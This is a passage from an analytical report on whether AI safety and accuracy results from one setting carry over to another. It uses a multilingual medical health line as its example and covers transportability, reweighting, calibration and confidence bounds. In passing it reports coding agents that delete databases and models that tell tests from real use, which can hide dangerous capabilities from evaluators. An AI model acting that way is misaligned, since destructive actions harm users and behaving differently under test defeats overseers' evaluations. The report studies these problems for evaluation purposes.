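The study has only 128 answers and one large model, some of whose calls failed, but the gap between the small models and the large one is still hard to dismiss. The second rater, who could not see the first rater's scores, gave the small models an average of 0.18 in Hausa and the large one 2.00. *HealMed* (2026) found a similar gap on multiple-choice and reasoning tests in nine languages. In Thai, Swahili and Zulu, proprietary models averaged 79 to 84% correct, while none of the open or medically specialised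 models exceeded 60%. A clinic that runs a small model on its own computers to save money therefore can't rely on test results from a large one.

A model's answers can change even between widely used languages. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) compared English with French and found that the language affected both the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. Only OpenAI's o3 showed no overall effect.

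Further training can also make an assistant much less safe in one language while leaving it almost unchanged in another. *HerHealthEval* (2026), a test on women's health, measured under-triage, the share of cases needing a doctor that a model labels as routine. After one model was trained further in several languages, its under-triage fell from 71.8% to 71.1% in English but rose from about 63% to 99.4% in French and Arabic, where it missed all but one of the 174 cases in each language. A check in English alone would have shown a slight improvement.

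The model's French and Arabic answers agreed 99.1% of the time because it classified almost every case as routine. Agreement between languages is therefore poor evidence of safety unless the answers are also correct. A version with a correction for risk reduced under-triage to 56–59% in all three languages, which is better than before the extra training but still far too high for a health line.

### What developers publish

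Suppliers could save the operator a lot of work by publishing their own safety results by language, but few do. Savoldi and colleagues surveyed 38 releases of models that accept speech and answer open-ended requests. Only 11 had documentation of both safety tests and the languages they covered, and only three of those covered languages other than English. The developer of one of the three, Phi-4-Multimodal, had tested it with spoken requests in eight languages. The model still had the second-highest unsafe rate in RedVox, so a buyer needs to see the results of a multilingual test, not just a statement that one was done.

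Some developers test in several languages but publish only a combined figure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. In Anthropic's own app, 99.53% of the answers to these requests were harmless. If each language had the same number of requests, all the harmful answers could be in Hindi, at a rate of 3.3%. That is unlikely, but the combined figure is consistent with it. The result for harmless requests on sensitive subjects is more informative. Without the app's instructions, the model refused 0% of them across the seven languages, which leaves almost no room for one language to do much worse than the others.

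Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports multilingual safety as a change from the previous model, so a reader who doesn't know the old rate can't work out the new one. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives scores in 14 languages for a model that classifies harmful content, but they come from a general-knowledge test, and OpenAI states that they don't directly assess how well the model classifies content. City B's operator could conclude from a good Hindi score that the model knows the language, but not that it would recognise a dangerous request in Hindi.

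## Sorting the existing evidence by whether it carries over

The operator now knows how city B's callers differ from city A's and which measures to trust. It also has these results from city A: the software's technical limits, recordings of bad failures, a ranking of competing products, miss rates for each group of callers, an overall miss rate, the score at which the software flags a call, and a report on how often nurses caught its mistakes. Some of these will hold almost unchanged in city B, others need a calculation first, and a few are of almost no use there.

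A result carries over when the operator has accounted for everything that both affects the result and differs between the two cities, either by measuring it in both places or by showing that the difference doesn't matter. City B's callers may support a different football team, but that doesn't affect whether the software misses an emergency. The software version has a large effect, but the operator doesn't need to account for it if both cities run the same one.

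### Transportability

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, turned this idea into mathematics. They call a result transportable if a researcher can work it out for the new population from the old experiment plus plain observation of the new population. In their first example, a trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment at each age, and New Yorkers are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, then

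effect in New York = sum over ages of (effect at that age in Los Angeles × share of people of that age in New York)

A drawing can show what this calculation assumes. For the health line, an arrow runs from "mixes languages" to "software misses the emergency", because mixing makes a miss more likely. Another arrow runs from a square labelled "city" to "mixes languages", because more callers mix in city B. No arrow runs straight from the square to "software misses the emergency", which assumes that callers who mix languages face the same risk in either city. If that is true, the operator can reweight city A's miss rates by city B's shares. If city B also has worse phone lines, the drawing needs another label for line quality, and the operator needs miss rates from city A for good and bad lines, but if the square has an arrow to every label, none of the evidence from city A carries over.

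Pearl and Bareinboim call these drawings selection diagrams. They designed them to study the effects of treatments, but the method also works for ordinary statistics such as a miss rate.

In their second example, reweighting can go wrong because the trial records people's language skills instead of their age. Skills don't affect how people respond to the treatment, but they tend to vary with age, which does. The Los Angeles result holds as it stands if New Yorkers' skills differ only because they learn earlier in life, but not if the skills differ because New Yorkers are older. The recorded skills could look the same in both cases.

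The health line could have the same problem. Suppose city A recorded only whether callers chose a greeting in the second language. Among emergency callers, 10% did. The software missed 12% of their emergencies and 3% of everyone else's, or 3.9% overall. In city B, 40% choose that greeting, so reweighting gives

0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 3% = 6.6%

But perhaps more people choose the greeting only because city B's menu offers it first. In that case the callers may speak just as they do in city A, and the true rate would still be 3.9%. The limit in the safety claim is 5%, so the operator's decision depends on why people choose the greeting, which the operator can't learn by counting choices.

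Pearl and Bareinboim's companion paper, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013), addresses how to decide, for any given diagram, whether what two populations share is enough to carry a result across. The answer depends on the diagram being accurate. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A diagram at least lets other people see the assumptions, so a nurse from city B can point out a missing arrow.

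### Engineering limits and demonstrated failures

A limit that comes from the software's design carries over with the software. If the recogniser stops listening after three minutes, it does so in both cities, provided the operator installs the same version with the same settings. The number of people it affects can still differ a lot between the cities.

Hospitals have seen this with the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the program's second version through 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The developer advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient has no blood count yet. The same rule left 9.8% of sepsis cases without a usable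 score at one health system and 30.1% at another. The researchers note that hospitals differ in how reliably they can take and process blood within an hour. Similarly, City B's operator can copy the three-minute limit from the manual, but it has to find out how many of its callers take longer than three minutes to mention chest pain.

A demonstrated failure also carries over well. One recording in which the software lost the word for "chest" as the caller changed language proves that this can happen, and the operator doesn't need to prove it again in city B. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. A few confirmed incidents may be enough to establish that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases. Such a finding doesn't show how often the failure happens,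 and it stops being relevant if the supplier has fixed the fault or if the conditions behind it can't occur in city B.

The absence of a failure is much weaker evidence. Kirgis and colleagues list tests in which agents did badly because of the test's set-up. Errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks in some evaluations, and adding a missing tool often raised scores by over 10%. A system that couldn't do something dangerous in such a test might manage it in use. Dangerous capabilities could also go undetected before release because models now more often distinguish tests from real use, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write.

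A selection diagram would include "the model recognises a test" as a label that affects behaviour and differs between any test and any real use. City A's clean result might then fail to carry over even to city A's own callers. This is hardly a concern for a speech recogniser, but it could be for a voice assistant built on a large general model. The strength of a clean result also depends on how many cases are behind it, and the operator has to calculate that effect separately.

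### Rankings of products

The operator might hope that the best product in city A will also be the best in city B, even if every product does worse there. This assumes that whatever makes city B harder affects all products about equally.

The best support for this hope comes from research on programs that label pictures. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested well-known programs on new photographs, collected in the same way as the standard test. On one version of the new set, none of the 13 best programs moved more than one place in the ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka review this and later work in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). Accuracy was about 11 to 14% lower on the re-collected photographs, but the ranking stayed much the same, both there and on other collections of pictures. They conclude that the standard test supports claims about which program is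 better, but not about how accurate a program will be elsewhere.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern across more than 3,000 trained models. For satellite images, they compared accuracy on the years the models were trained on with accuracy on later years in the region where they did worst. After rescaling, accuracy on the training years accounted for 98% of the variation in that later, worst-region accuracy.

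The pattern broke down when Miller and colleagues trained models to spot tumours in tissue samples and tested them on samples from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals were between about 50% (no better than chance) and 95% accurate at the new one. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and the models evidently differed in how much they relied on the look of the training samples. A buyer who chose the top model from the first test could have ended up with one that did no better than chance at the new hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the relation can reverse, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data have lower accuracy on new data. Mistakes in the training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, are enough to cause this.

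Rankings of speech products carry over only some of the time. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) compared synthetic voices in Indian languages and found that their ranking changed only modestly between plain text, text with symbols and text that mixed languages. In *Benchmarking Akan ASR Models Across Domain-Specific Datasets* (2025), the speech recogniser that did best on one collection of Akan, a Ghanaian language, got 29% of characters wrong on another, while a rival got 21% wrong.

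*Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (Gündüz, 2026) describes how a ranking can mislead. Gündüz fine-tuned a version of Whisper on 997 hours of Turkish speech, and it ranked first by overall average on a public Turkish leaderboard. The table shows the word error rate (WER), in per cent, on two of the leaderboard's test sets.

| Model | Public set of media speech | Private set of noisy recordings |
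|---|---|---|
| Gündüz's model | 9.0 | 12.8 |
| The smaller Whisper model it started from | 12.2 | 11.9 |
| The larger Whisper model, unmodified | 11.9 | 11.4 |

The extra training had made the model better at the kinds of speech in the added data and worse at other kinds. Nobody outside the leaderboard can inspect the private set, so Gündüz used another team's test, which had 100 sentences under 20 sound conditions. The original model beat every further-trained version in every group of conditions. Gündüz had checked a later version before submitting it, but missed the problem because the test recordings came from the same sources as the training data.

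City A's ranking is therefore most useful when the differences between products are large and no supplier has tuned its product to the test. The operator can use the ranking to choose two or three products to try in city B, but shouldn't use it to pick a single winner, especially if the top scores are close.

### Failure rates by group

A miss rate for one group of callers carries over if the group's label means the same thing in both cities. Otherwise there is conditional shift, which reweighting can't reveal.

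City A's records may also leave out some of the emergencies the software missed. Suppose the city counted a call as an emergency only if a hospital confirmed it, and callers went to hospital mostly when a nurse told them to. An emergency that both the software and the nurse overlooked might never appear in the figures. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) present a method that corrects for both this problem and a changed mix of people. It estimates a model's error in a new population before anyone uses the model there. On hospital records, its estimates were closer to the true error than those of methods that correct for only one of the two problems. The method needs records of the features that determined whose outcomes were checked. If nurses sent people to hospital because of a tone of voice that nobody wrote down, the estimate could still be wrong.

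### Overall averages

An overall rate depends on city A's mix of callers, so covariate shift alone can change it. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) points out that covariate shift alone can also change the share of true cases a model catches and its share of false alarms.

Medicine has a long record of such changes. Researchers there often report a c-statistic (or area under the curve), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who has the condition than to one who doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 104 models for heart disease. The median c-statistic was 0.76 on the developers' own data and 0.64 on outside data, so the typical model lost nearly half of its advantage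 over guessing. About a third of the drop arose because the outside patients were more alike and so harder to tell apart.

An average can also depend on clues that exist only where the system was first tested. Van Calster and colleagues describe a program that detected hip fractures in X-rays with a c-statistic of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, pain, type of scanner, urgency of the X-ray and other respects, the c-statistic fell to 0.52. The program had apparently relied a good deal on patterns in which patients doctors send to which scanner, and those patterns may differ at another hospital.

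The drop in average score varies from task to task. In *Auto-MD-bench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents build prediction models for 15 medical tasks, five of which tested the models on patients from another place or period. Scores count only the improvement over a no-skill prediction. The table shows the score in the new setting as a share of the score in the original setting.

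| Task | New setting | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | Other hospitals | 99–100% |
| Death from breast cancer | Later years | 97–103% |
| Return of breast cancer, or death | From a patient registry to a clinical trial | 85–99% |
| Onset of sepsis | Another hospital | 41–63% |
| Onset of sepsis, with 500 local patients added to the training data | Another hospital | 34–67% |

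The agents built separate models for each setting, and the two sepsis scores come from different test patients, so the sepsis figures don't show one model getting worse when it moved. The agents also trained the sepsis models on data from only one hospital system, but the intensive-care models on data from many hospitals. The sepsis score penalises late and false alarms, while the other scores in the table measure only how well the model ranks patients.

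Any of these could explain part of the loss, so the results don't prove that sepsis models carry over less well than models for other conditions. They show that the same agents could produce one model that held up in a new hospital and another that kept only half its score. An operator can't tell which kind it has just from knowing that medical software usually carries over well. Data from the 500 local patients helped Codex, one of the better agents, raise the share of the original score it kept from 52% to 67%, a useful gain but well short of the original score.

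### Fairness gaps

A gap between two groups carries over only if both groups' rates stay the same or change by the same amount. Neither is likely when noise affects one group's speech more than the other's. The accent gaps described earlier also varied a lot with the accent and the text, so a single figure is a poor predictor of the gap in a new city.

The direction of a performance gap between patient groups may carry over better than its size. In Auto-MD-bench's four tasks on death in intensive care, the oldest third of patients had the lowest score in every valid experiment. The size of the gap was fairly stable too, with an average difference of 0.065 to 0.084 between the best- and worst-served age groups. However, two of the four tasks used the same test patients. In Wong and colleagues' hospitals, the sepsis model's performance in a group closely followed how common sepsis was in that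 group, so its gaps could change in a hospital where old and young patients differ less in their risk of sepsis.

A gap between groups on one measure doesn't guarantee a gap on another. In the NatWest study of British accents, Haq and colleagues compared WER with the share of requests that the system turned into exactly the right instruction for the bank's software. Models with lower WER generally got more requests right (a correlation of −0.93), so WER was a good guide to which model to choose. But for four versions of one recogniser, using WER to decide which group needed help would have meant choosing the wrong one. These versions made slightly more word errors on speakers from southern England than on Scottish speakers, but still got slightly more of the southern speakers' requests right.

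City A's operator may also have reported finding no gap between callers who mix languages and those who don't. Only 5% of its callers mix languages, so the test could easily have missed a large gap.

### Confidence scores and alarm thresholds

Many systems give each case a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold. In a new place, the scores can still rank cases correctly but correspond to different levels of risk. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about one in ten should have the condition. Researchers call this calibration, and Van Calster and colleagues warn that a change of place or time usually harms it more than it harms the ranking.

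EuroSCORE predicts deaths after heart surgery. At the start of a ten-year study in Great Britain and Ireland, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its c-statistic, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, showed no steady decline, so a hospital that checked only the ranking would have seen nothing wrong. Researchers tested another model, which predicted deaths from COVID-19, on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. They estimated that the number of deaths in a new group could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of the predicted number to nearly twice that number.

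The Epic Sepsis Model shows what this does to alarms. Epic Systems released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. A review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, recalls an outside test in which the model had a c-statistic of 0.63 and caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, its c-statistic in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic replaced it with a second version in 2022, which Wong and colleagues tested at these four health systems:

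| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c-statistic | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Typical warning before clinicians acted (hours) | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The second version beat the first at all four health systems and at every threshold, so the ranking of the two versions carried over, but the choice of threshold didn't. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would have had more alerts to deal with if it had used Michigan's threshold of 14. All four systems had adjusted the model to their own past patients before they switched it on, but their thresholds still differed. The adjustment may even have widened the differences, since separately adjusted models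 needn't use the scale in the same way.

A good overall score doesn't guarantee that a model's predicted risks are accurate. In Auto-MD-bench, two models that predicted which diabetes patients would return to hospital had almost identical c-statistics (0.670 and 0.671), which measure how well a model ranks patients by risk. But one model's predicted risks were off by 0.6 percentage points on average and the other's by 15.4. City B's operator should therefore set the threshold from city B's own calls, even if it trusts the software to rank those calls correctly.

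### Results of human oversight

Suppose the software in city A misses 4 in every 100 emergencies, and nurses who listen to unflagged calls find half of those, leaving 2. In city B the software misses 8 in every 100. The nurses there speak only one of the callers' languages and find a quarter of the missed emergencies, leaving 6. The software misses twice as many emergencies in city B as in city A, but three times as many people are left without help.

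City A's result depended on the nurses having certain skills, enough time and a better source than the software's own transcript. Mukundan and colleagues say that external validity has to cover workflows, among other things, and workflows vary even between hospitals that use the same product. In the sepsis study, the typical warning came 7.1 hours before clinicians acted in Michigan, but only 1.4 hours before they acted at Emory. Staff had to review 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that would begin within the next 12 hours. A team that copes with 21 alerts per case might start to ignore them at 35.

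Oversight results can also go out of date in the place where they were collected. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if staff successfully treat the patients a model marks as high-risk, fewer of those patients fall ill, and the model then appears to have been wrong. For city B, the operator should treat the nurses' ability to catch mistakes as untested, but it can still reuse what city A learned about organising the work, such as letting nurses hear the recording.

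### The eight kinds of evidence compared

| Evidence | What it assumes | How well it carries over | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed engineering limits | The version and settings are the same | Very well | The same limit affects more people |
| Demonstrated failure or ability | The conditions behind it can occur again | Very well, as proof that it is possible | It gives no rate, and finding nothing proves little |
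| Ranking of products | The change affects all products about equally | Often well, if the differences are large | A product suits the old test too closely |
| Failure rate by group | The label means the same in both places | Well, after reweighting, if the assumption holds | The label hides a difference, or records omit some failures |
| Overall average | The mix of people and their failure rates are the same | Poorly | The mix changes, or local clues disappear |
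| Fairness gap | Both groups' rates stay the same or change equally | The direction sometimes, the size less often | Noise or equipment affects one group more |
| Confidence scores and thresholds | A score means the same risk in both places | Poorly | Too many missed cases or false alarms |
| Human oversight | Staff have the same skills, time and information | Very poorly | Staff miss what the software misses |

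### Whether large general models need less local testing

A supplier may reply that these warnings come from small, specialised models. It may argue that its own model was trained on speech and text from all over the world, probably including data like city B's, so a long local test would only delay a service people need.

Some evidence supports this. Gündüz's specialised model did worse than the general model it came from when the recordings changed. In the Hausa medical test, the large model did far better than the small ones. Miller and colleagues found that wider training can also make results more predictable. Among programs that identified animals in photographs, accuracy at familiar camera sites accounted for 88% of the variation in accuracy at new sites if the programs had first been trained on a large general collection of pictures, and 54% if they hadn't.

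On the tissue samples, however, the same kind of wider training did not strengthen the link. Miller and colleagues also tried altering the training images in many ways, which reduced the differences between models at the new hospital but didn't remove them. General pictures from the internet include few stained tissue slides, so the wider training may not have added much relevant variety. An operator has the same difficulty with a speech model, because it usually can't inspect the training data to see how many people describe chest pain in city B's mixture of languages.

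A model can also be more robust than a specialised one and still make many errors. The larger Whisper model did best on the noisy Turkish recordings, but it got about one word in nine wrong. Bengio and colleagues' concern about models recognising tests is also most relevant to the models with the widest training, so a good test result may be weaker evidence of how those models behave in use.

Wider training affects only some of the arrows in the diagram. It may make the software less sensitive to how a caller speaks, but it doesn't change how many callers have an emergency, how good their phone lines are, or which languages the nurses understand. The alarm threshold and the results of oversight depend on those local facts, so a better model doesn't remove the need to check them.

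The supplier could make its case with results from many places instead of a description of its training data. Van Calster and colleagues recommend developing a model on data from several sites, leaving out each site in turn and testing the model on it. If the model performed about equally well in ten cities it had not been trained on, the operator would have good reason to expect similar performance in an eleventh and could plan a smaller local test. The operator should ask for the worst of the ten results as well as the average, since city B could resemble the worst-performing city.

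## Calculating what the old results are worth

City A's miss rates for each group can carry over to city B only after the operator adjusts them for city B's mix of callers. Engineers call this mix, the share of real use that falls into each group, the operational profile. It's easy to trust the adjusted result too much, because a large test in city A may include very few calls of a kind that is common in city B.

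### Reweighting by group

The operator reweights the old results by multiplying each group's old failure rate by its new share and adding up the results. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a program that tells dogs from cats. It correctly identifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Both figures are correct for the animals tested. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a customer there would get 90.7%, which either tester could have calculated by reweighting.

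Suppose the health line's test in city A covered 3,000 emergency calls, of which the software missed 95. Only 60 of the 3,000 calls, or 2%, came from callers who mix languages. Such callers make up 5% of city A's emergency callers, but the calculation depends on their share of the test.

| Callers | Calls tested | Missed | Miss rate | Share in city B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 2,940 | 88 | 3.0% | 60% |
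| Mixed languages | 60 | 7 | 11.7% | 40% |

For city B, the operator gets

0.6 × 3.0% + 0.4 × 11.7% = 6.5%

This is about twice the 3.2% measured in the test, and it is much less certain. Seven misses in 60 calls are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 5% to 23%, so city B's overall rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. The safety claim's limit of 5% lies inside that range. City B is probably over the limit, but the operator would need more mixed-language calls to be sure.

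### Weights for individual calls

Callers also differ in age, phone line, background noise and much else. Ten yes-or-no features already produce 1,024 groups, most of which would contain no calls at all. The operator can instead give each call its own weight:

weight = how common such calls are in the new population / how common they are in the test

The estimated failure rate is then the total weight of the missed calls divided by the total weight of all calls. With the two groups above, each mixed-language call has a weight of 40% / 2% = 20 and every other call a weight of 60% / 98% = 0.61, which gives 6.5% again. With many features, a statistical model has to estimate the weights by comparing emergency calls from the two cities. This doesn't require data on how the software performed on city B's calls.

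*Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) uses such weights to evaluate software that classifies sounds, when the labelled recordings don't represent the sounds it will process in use. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) applies them to people's ratings of AI answers, when the raters differ from the future users. For example, the raters might be young online workers, while the future users of a healthcare chatbot are mostly older.

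Large weights make an estimate less precise. A common measure of the loss, which *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) credits to the statistician Kish, is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

For the health line, the effective sample size is 3,000² / (60 × 20² + 2,940 × 0.61²), or about 359, so the weighted estimate is roughly as precise as one from 359 calls drawn from city B's own mix. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a method for comparing language models, checks both the effective sample size as a share of the real one (12% here) and the share of the total weight that falls on a single case. On the health line, one wrongly labelled mixed-language call would shift the estimate for city B by two thirds of a percentage point, compared with a thirtieth of a point for the unweighted rate.

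Guerdan and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a prediction. For the health line, a model would learn from city A's calls to predict which emergencies the software misses. The operator would average the model's predictions over city B's calls, then correct that average with the weighted prediction errors from city A. If the predictions are good, the errors are small, so even large weights have little effect on the estimate. The estimate is sound if either the predictions or the weights are good enough. But like plain reweighting, this method fails under conditional shift.

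### When the test found no failures

Suppose the software missed none of the 3,000 emergencies. Reweighting doesn't help, because it gives a miss rate of 0% for city B whatever the shares are. The operator needs a confidence bound, which is the highest miss rate that the test results do not rule out at a chosen confidence level.

If the true failure rate is q, the chance of N tests without a failure is (1 − q)^N. For 95% confidence, the operator looks for the q at which this chance falls to 5%, a figure that statisticians call alpha (α). The answer is very close to

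bound = ln(1/α) / N = 3.0 / 3,000 = 0.1%

where ln is the natural logarithm. This holds only if the test had the same mix of cases as real use. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out what happens when it did not. They were concerned with software that shuts down a nuclear reactor when something goes wrong. Engineers at the British power station Sizewell B put such software through 5,000 simulated incidents to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000. But nobody knows exactly how often each kind of incident will occur.

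Their argument takes a few steps. Let group i have n_i tests, an unknown failure rate q_i and a share p_i in the new population. The chance of a clean test is the product of (1 − q_i)^n_i over all groups, and the test rules out any set of failure rates for which this chance is below α. Since (1 − q)^n is never larger than e^(−nq), the sets that remain must all satisfy

n_1 q_1 + n_2 q_2 + … ≤ ln(1/α)

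The left side is the number of failures the test should have produced on average. So at 95% confidence, a test with no failures rules out any set of rates that should have produced more than 3.0 failures on average.

The overall failure rate in the new population is p_1 q_1 + p_2 q_2 + …, and the question is how high this can be when there are only 3.0 expected failures to share out among the groups. Assigning one expected failure to group i raises that group's failure rate by 1/n_i, and the overall rate by p_i/n_i. In the worst case, all of them belong to the group where p_i/n_i is largest, which gives

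bound = largest value of (p_i / n_i) × ln(1/α)

A group needs at least three tests for this at 95% confidence, or five at 99%. With fewer, the formula would give the group a failure rate above 100%, and the bound would still hold but be higher than necessary.

The same result can be written as a scale factor:

S = largest value of (new share / tested share)

The new bound is S times the old one, as if the test had included only N/S cases. All the cases from the group that sets S count toward the new bound. Cases from each other group count only up to the number needed to reproduce the new mix.

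S can't fall below 1, because shares add up to 100% and one group can shrink only if another grows. Any change in the mix therefore weakens a clean result, even a change towards cases that engineers expect to be easier, since a test without failures contains no evidence about which cases are easier.

Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 clean tests in five classes, one of which has only six tests. If the new mix matches the test mix, the bound is 0.1%. If the small class grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of use, S is 51 and the bound rises to 5.1%. An exact calculation gives 4.0%, about forty times the original bound. The two results differ because replacing (1 − q)^n with e^(−nq) is a rough approximation when n is six.

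With 300 extra tests in the small class, the bound stays at 0.1% if that class grows by ten percentage points, but it can still rise to about 0.23% if a different class grows instead. To guarantee 0.1% whichever class grows, the engineers would need 300 extra tests in every class, making the test 50% larger.

Dividing 3.0 by the effective sample size can give a dangerously low bound. Bishop and Povyakalo show this for an older formula by the engineer Ehrenberger, which amounts to the same calculation. In their example it gives 0.6%, when the true bound is 4.0%. (They print 0.2%, apparently because they left out the factor of 3.0.) The effective sample size describes the precision of an average when the groups fail at similar rates, but a bound also has to allow for the possibility that every undetected failure lies in the group tested least.

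### The health line's 60 mixed-language calls

For the health line, the share of mixed-language calls rises from 2% of the test to 40% in city B, so S is 20. The bound becomes

0.40 / 60 × 3.0 = 2.0%

Only 150 of the 3,000 tests remain relevant: the 60 mixed-language calls and 90 of the others. Even in city A, where 5% of emergency callers mix languages, the operator can claim only 0.25%.

The operator can lower the bound by testing more mixed-language emergency calls. If one call in 100 is an emergency and callers mix languages in 40% of those, city B's line receives one such call in every 250.

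| Further mixed-language emergencies, none missed | 95% bound for city B | Calls to the line needed to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0 |
| 60 | 1.0% | 15,000 |
| 240 | 0.4% | 60,000 |
| 540 | 0.2% | 135,000 |
| 1,140 | 0.1% | 285,000 |

The operator may not need to get back to 0.1%, which would take a huge effort. Its safety claim allows up to 5% of emergencies to go unflagged, and 2.0% is well under that. If the limit had been one in 1,000, as at Sizewell B, the evidence from city A would have fallen far short.

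The table also assumes that the software misses none of the further calls. After a failure, a nuclear engineer usually has the software corrected and restarts testing from zero. But a health line has to expect some misses, and each one raises the bound. With one miss in N tests on a matching mix, the bound is about 4.7/N instead of 3.0/N.

The 40% is itself an estimate. If the true share could be as high as 50%, the operator should use 50%, which gives a bound of 2.5%. When an operator knows almost nothing about the mix except that no group exceeds some share, Bishop and Povyakalo's formula gives the number of clean tests that every group needs:

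tests per group = (largest possible share / target bound) × ln(1/α)

If the largest possible share is 50% and the target is 1%, 150 calls are needed from each group, however small the group turns out to be.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

A bound of 2.0% does not mean that the miss rate is probably close to 2.0%, or that the software is 95% likely to be safe. To find out how much a clean test should change someone's mind, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two possibilities, a worrying failure rate and an acceptable one, here half as high. A clean test of n cases multiplies the odds in favour of the acceptable rate by

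[(1 − acceptable rate) / (1 − worrying rate)]^n

The table applies this to the 60 mixed-language calls.

| Worrying miss rate | Acceptable miss rate | Effect of 60 clean calls on the odds | Clean calls needed to multiply the odds by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | × 26 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.5% | × 1.4 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | × 1.03 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | × 1.003 | 46,049 |

So the 60 calls are strong evidence that the software doesn't miss one mixed-language emergency in ten. They are almost no evidence about whether it misses one in 1,000, because a system with either of the two rates in that row would very probably have passed.

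Safety tests work well for common harms, and Kaur is arguing partly against critics who consider them close to worthless. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, can shift the odds more than tenfold when the worrying rate is 1%. But a model that gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000 would still have a 59% chance of passing all 520. For a harm that rare, one observed failure shifts belief more than a clean result does.

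The shift needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the operator thinks opening an unsafe line would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds that the line is safe. Under Kaur's rule, the evidence needs to multiply those odds by 100. That takes 915 clean calls if the worrying rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

For the rarest harms, such as the voice assistant recommending a lethal dose, ordinary test calls will never be enough. A deliberate search can be much more efficient. In Kaur's illustration, a team of testers who follow up each answer would find the fault 90% of the time in an unsafe system and raise a false alarm 10% of the time in an acceptable one. If one search finds nothing, the odds that the system is safe rise ninefold. Getting the same increase from routine prompts would take about 4,400 of them, if a failure rate of 0.1% counts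 as worrying. However, it is hard to know whether the team really would succeed 90% of the time. Kaur suggests measuring this on a system known to have the fault, which few developers report doing.

### Where the calculation fails

Everything so far depends on two conditions, which *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) sets out for weighting in general. The old data must include every kind of case found in the new population, and within each kind, the cases and their outcomes must be the same as before.

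Conditional shift violates the second condition. If city B's mixed-language callers switch languages mid-sentence and city A's did not, the software could miss 20% of mixed-language emergencies in city B, or at least 8% of all emergencies there, while the formula still gives 2.0%. The 95% confidence accounts only for chance in which calls were in the test. A bigger test in city A would make the problem worse, because it would lower the bound without changing the miss rate in city B. Kaur makes the general point that without an assumption linking the test to real use, a clean result puts no upper limit on harm in use.

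The first condition fails when the new population includes a group that nobody tested. Suppose 5% of city B's emergency callers speak a third language that no one in the test spoke. The evidence doesn't rule out the software missing all of them. That adds 5 points to the 2.0% from the mixed-language callers, so the bound is 7.0% and the line no longer meets its claim. More tests on the other groups could not bring the bound below 5%.

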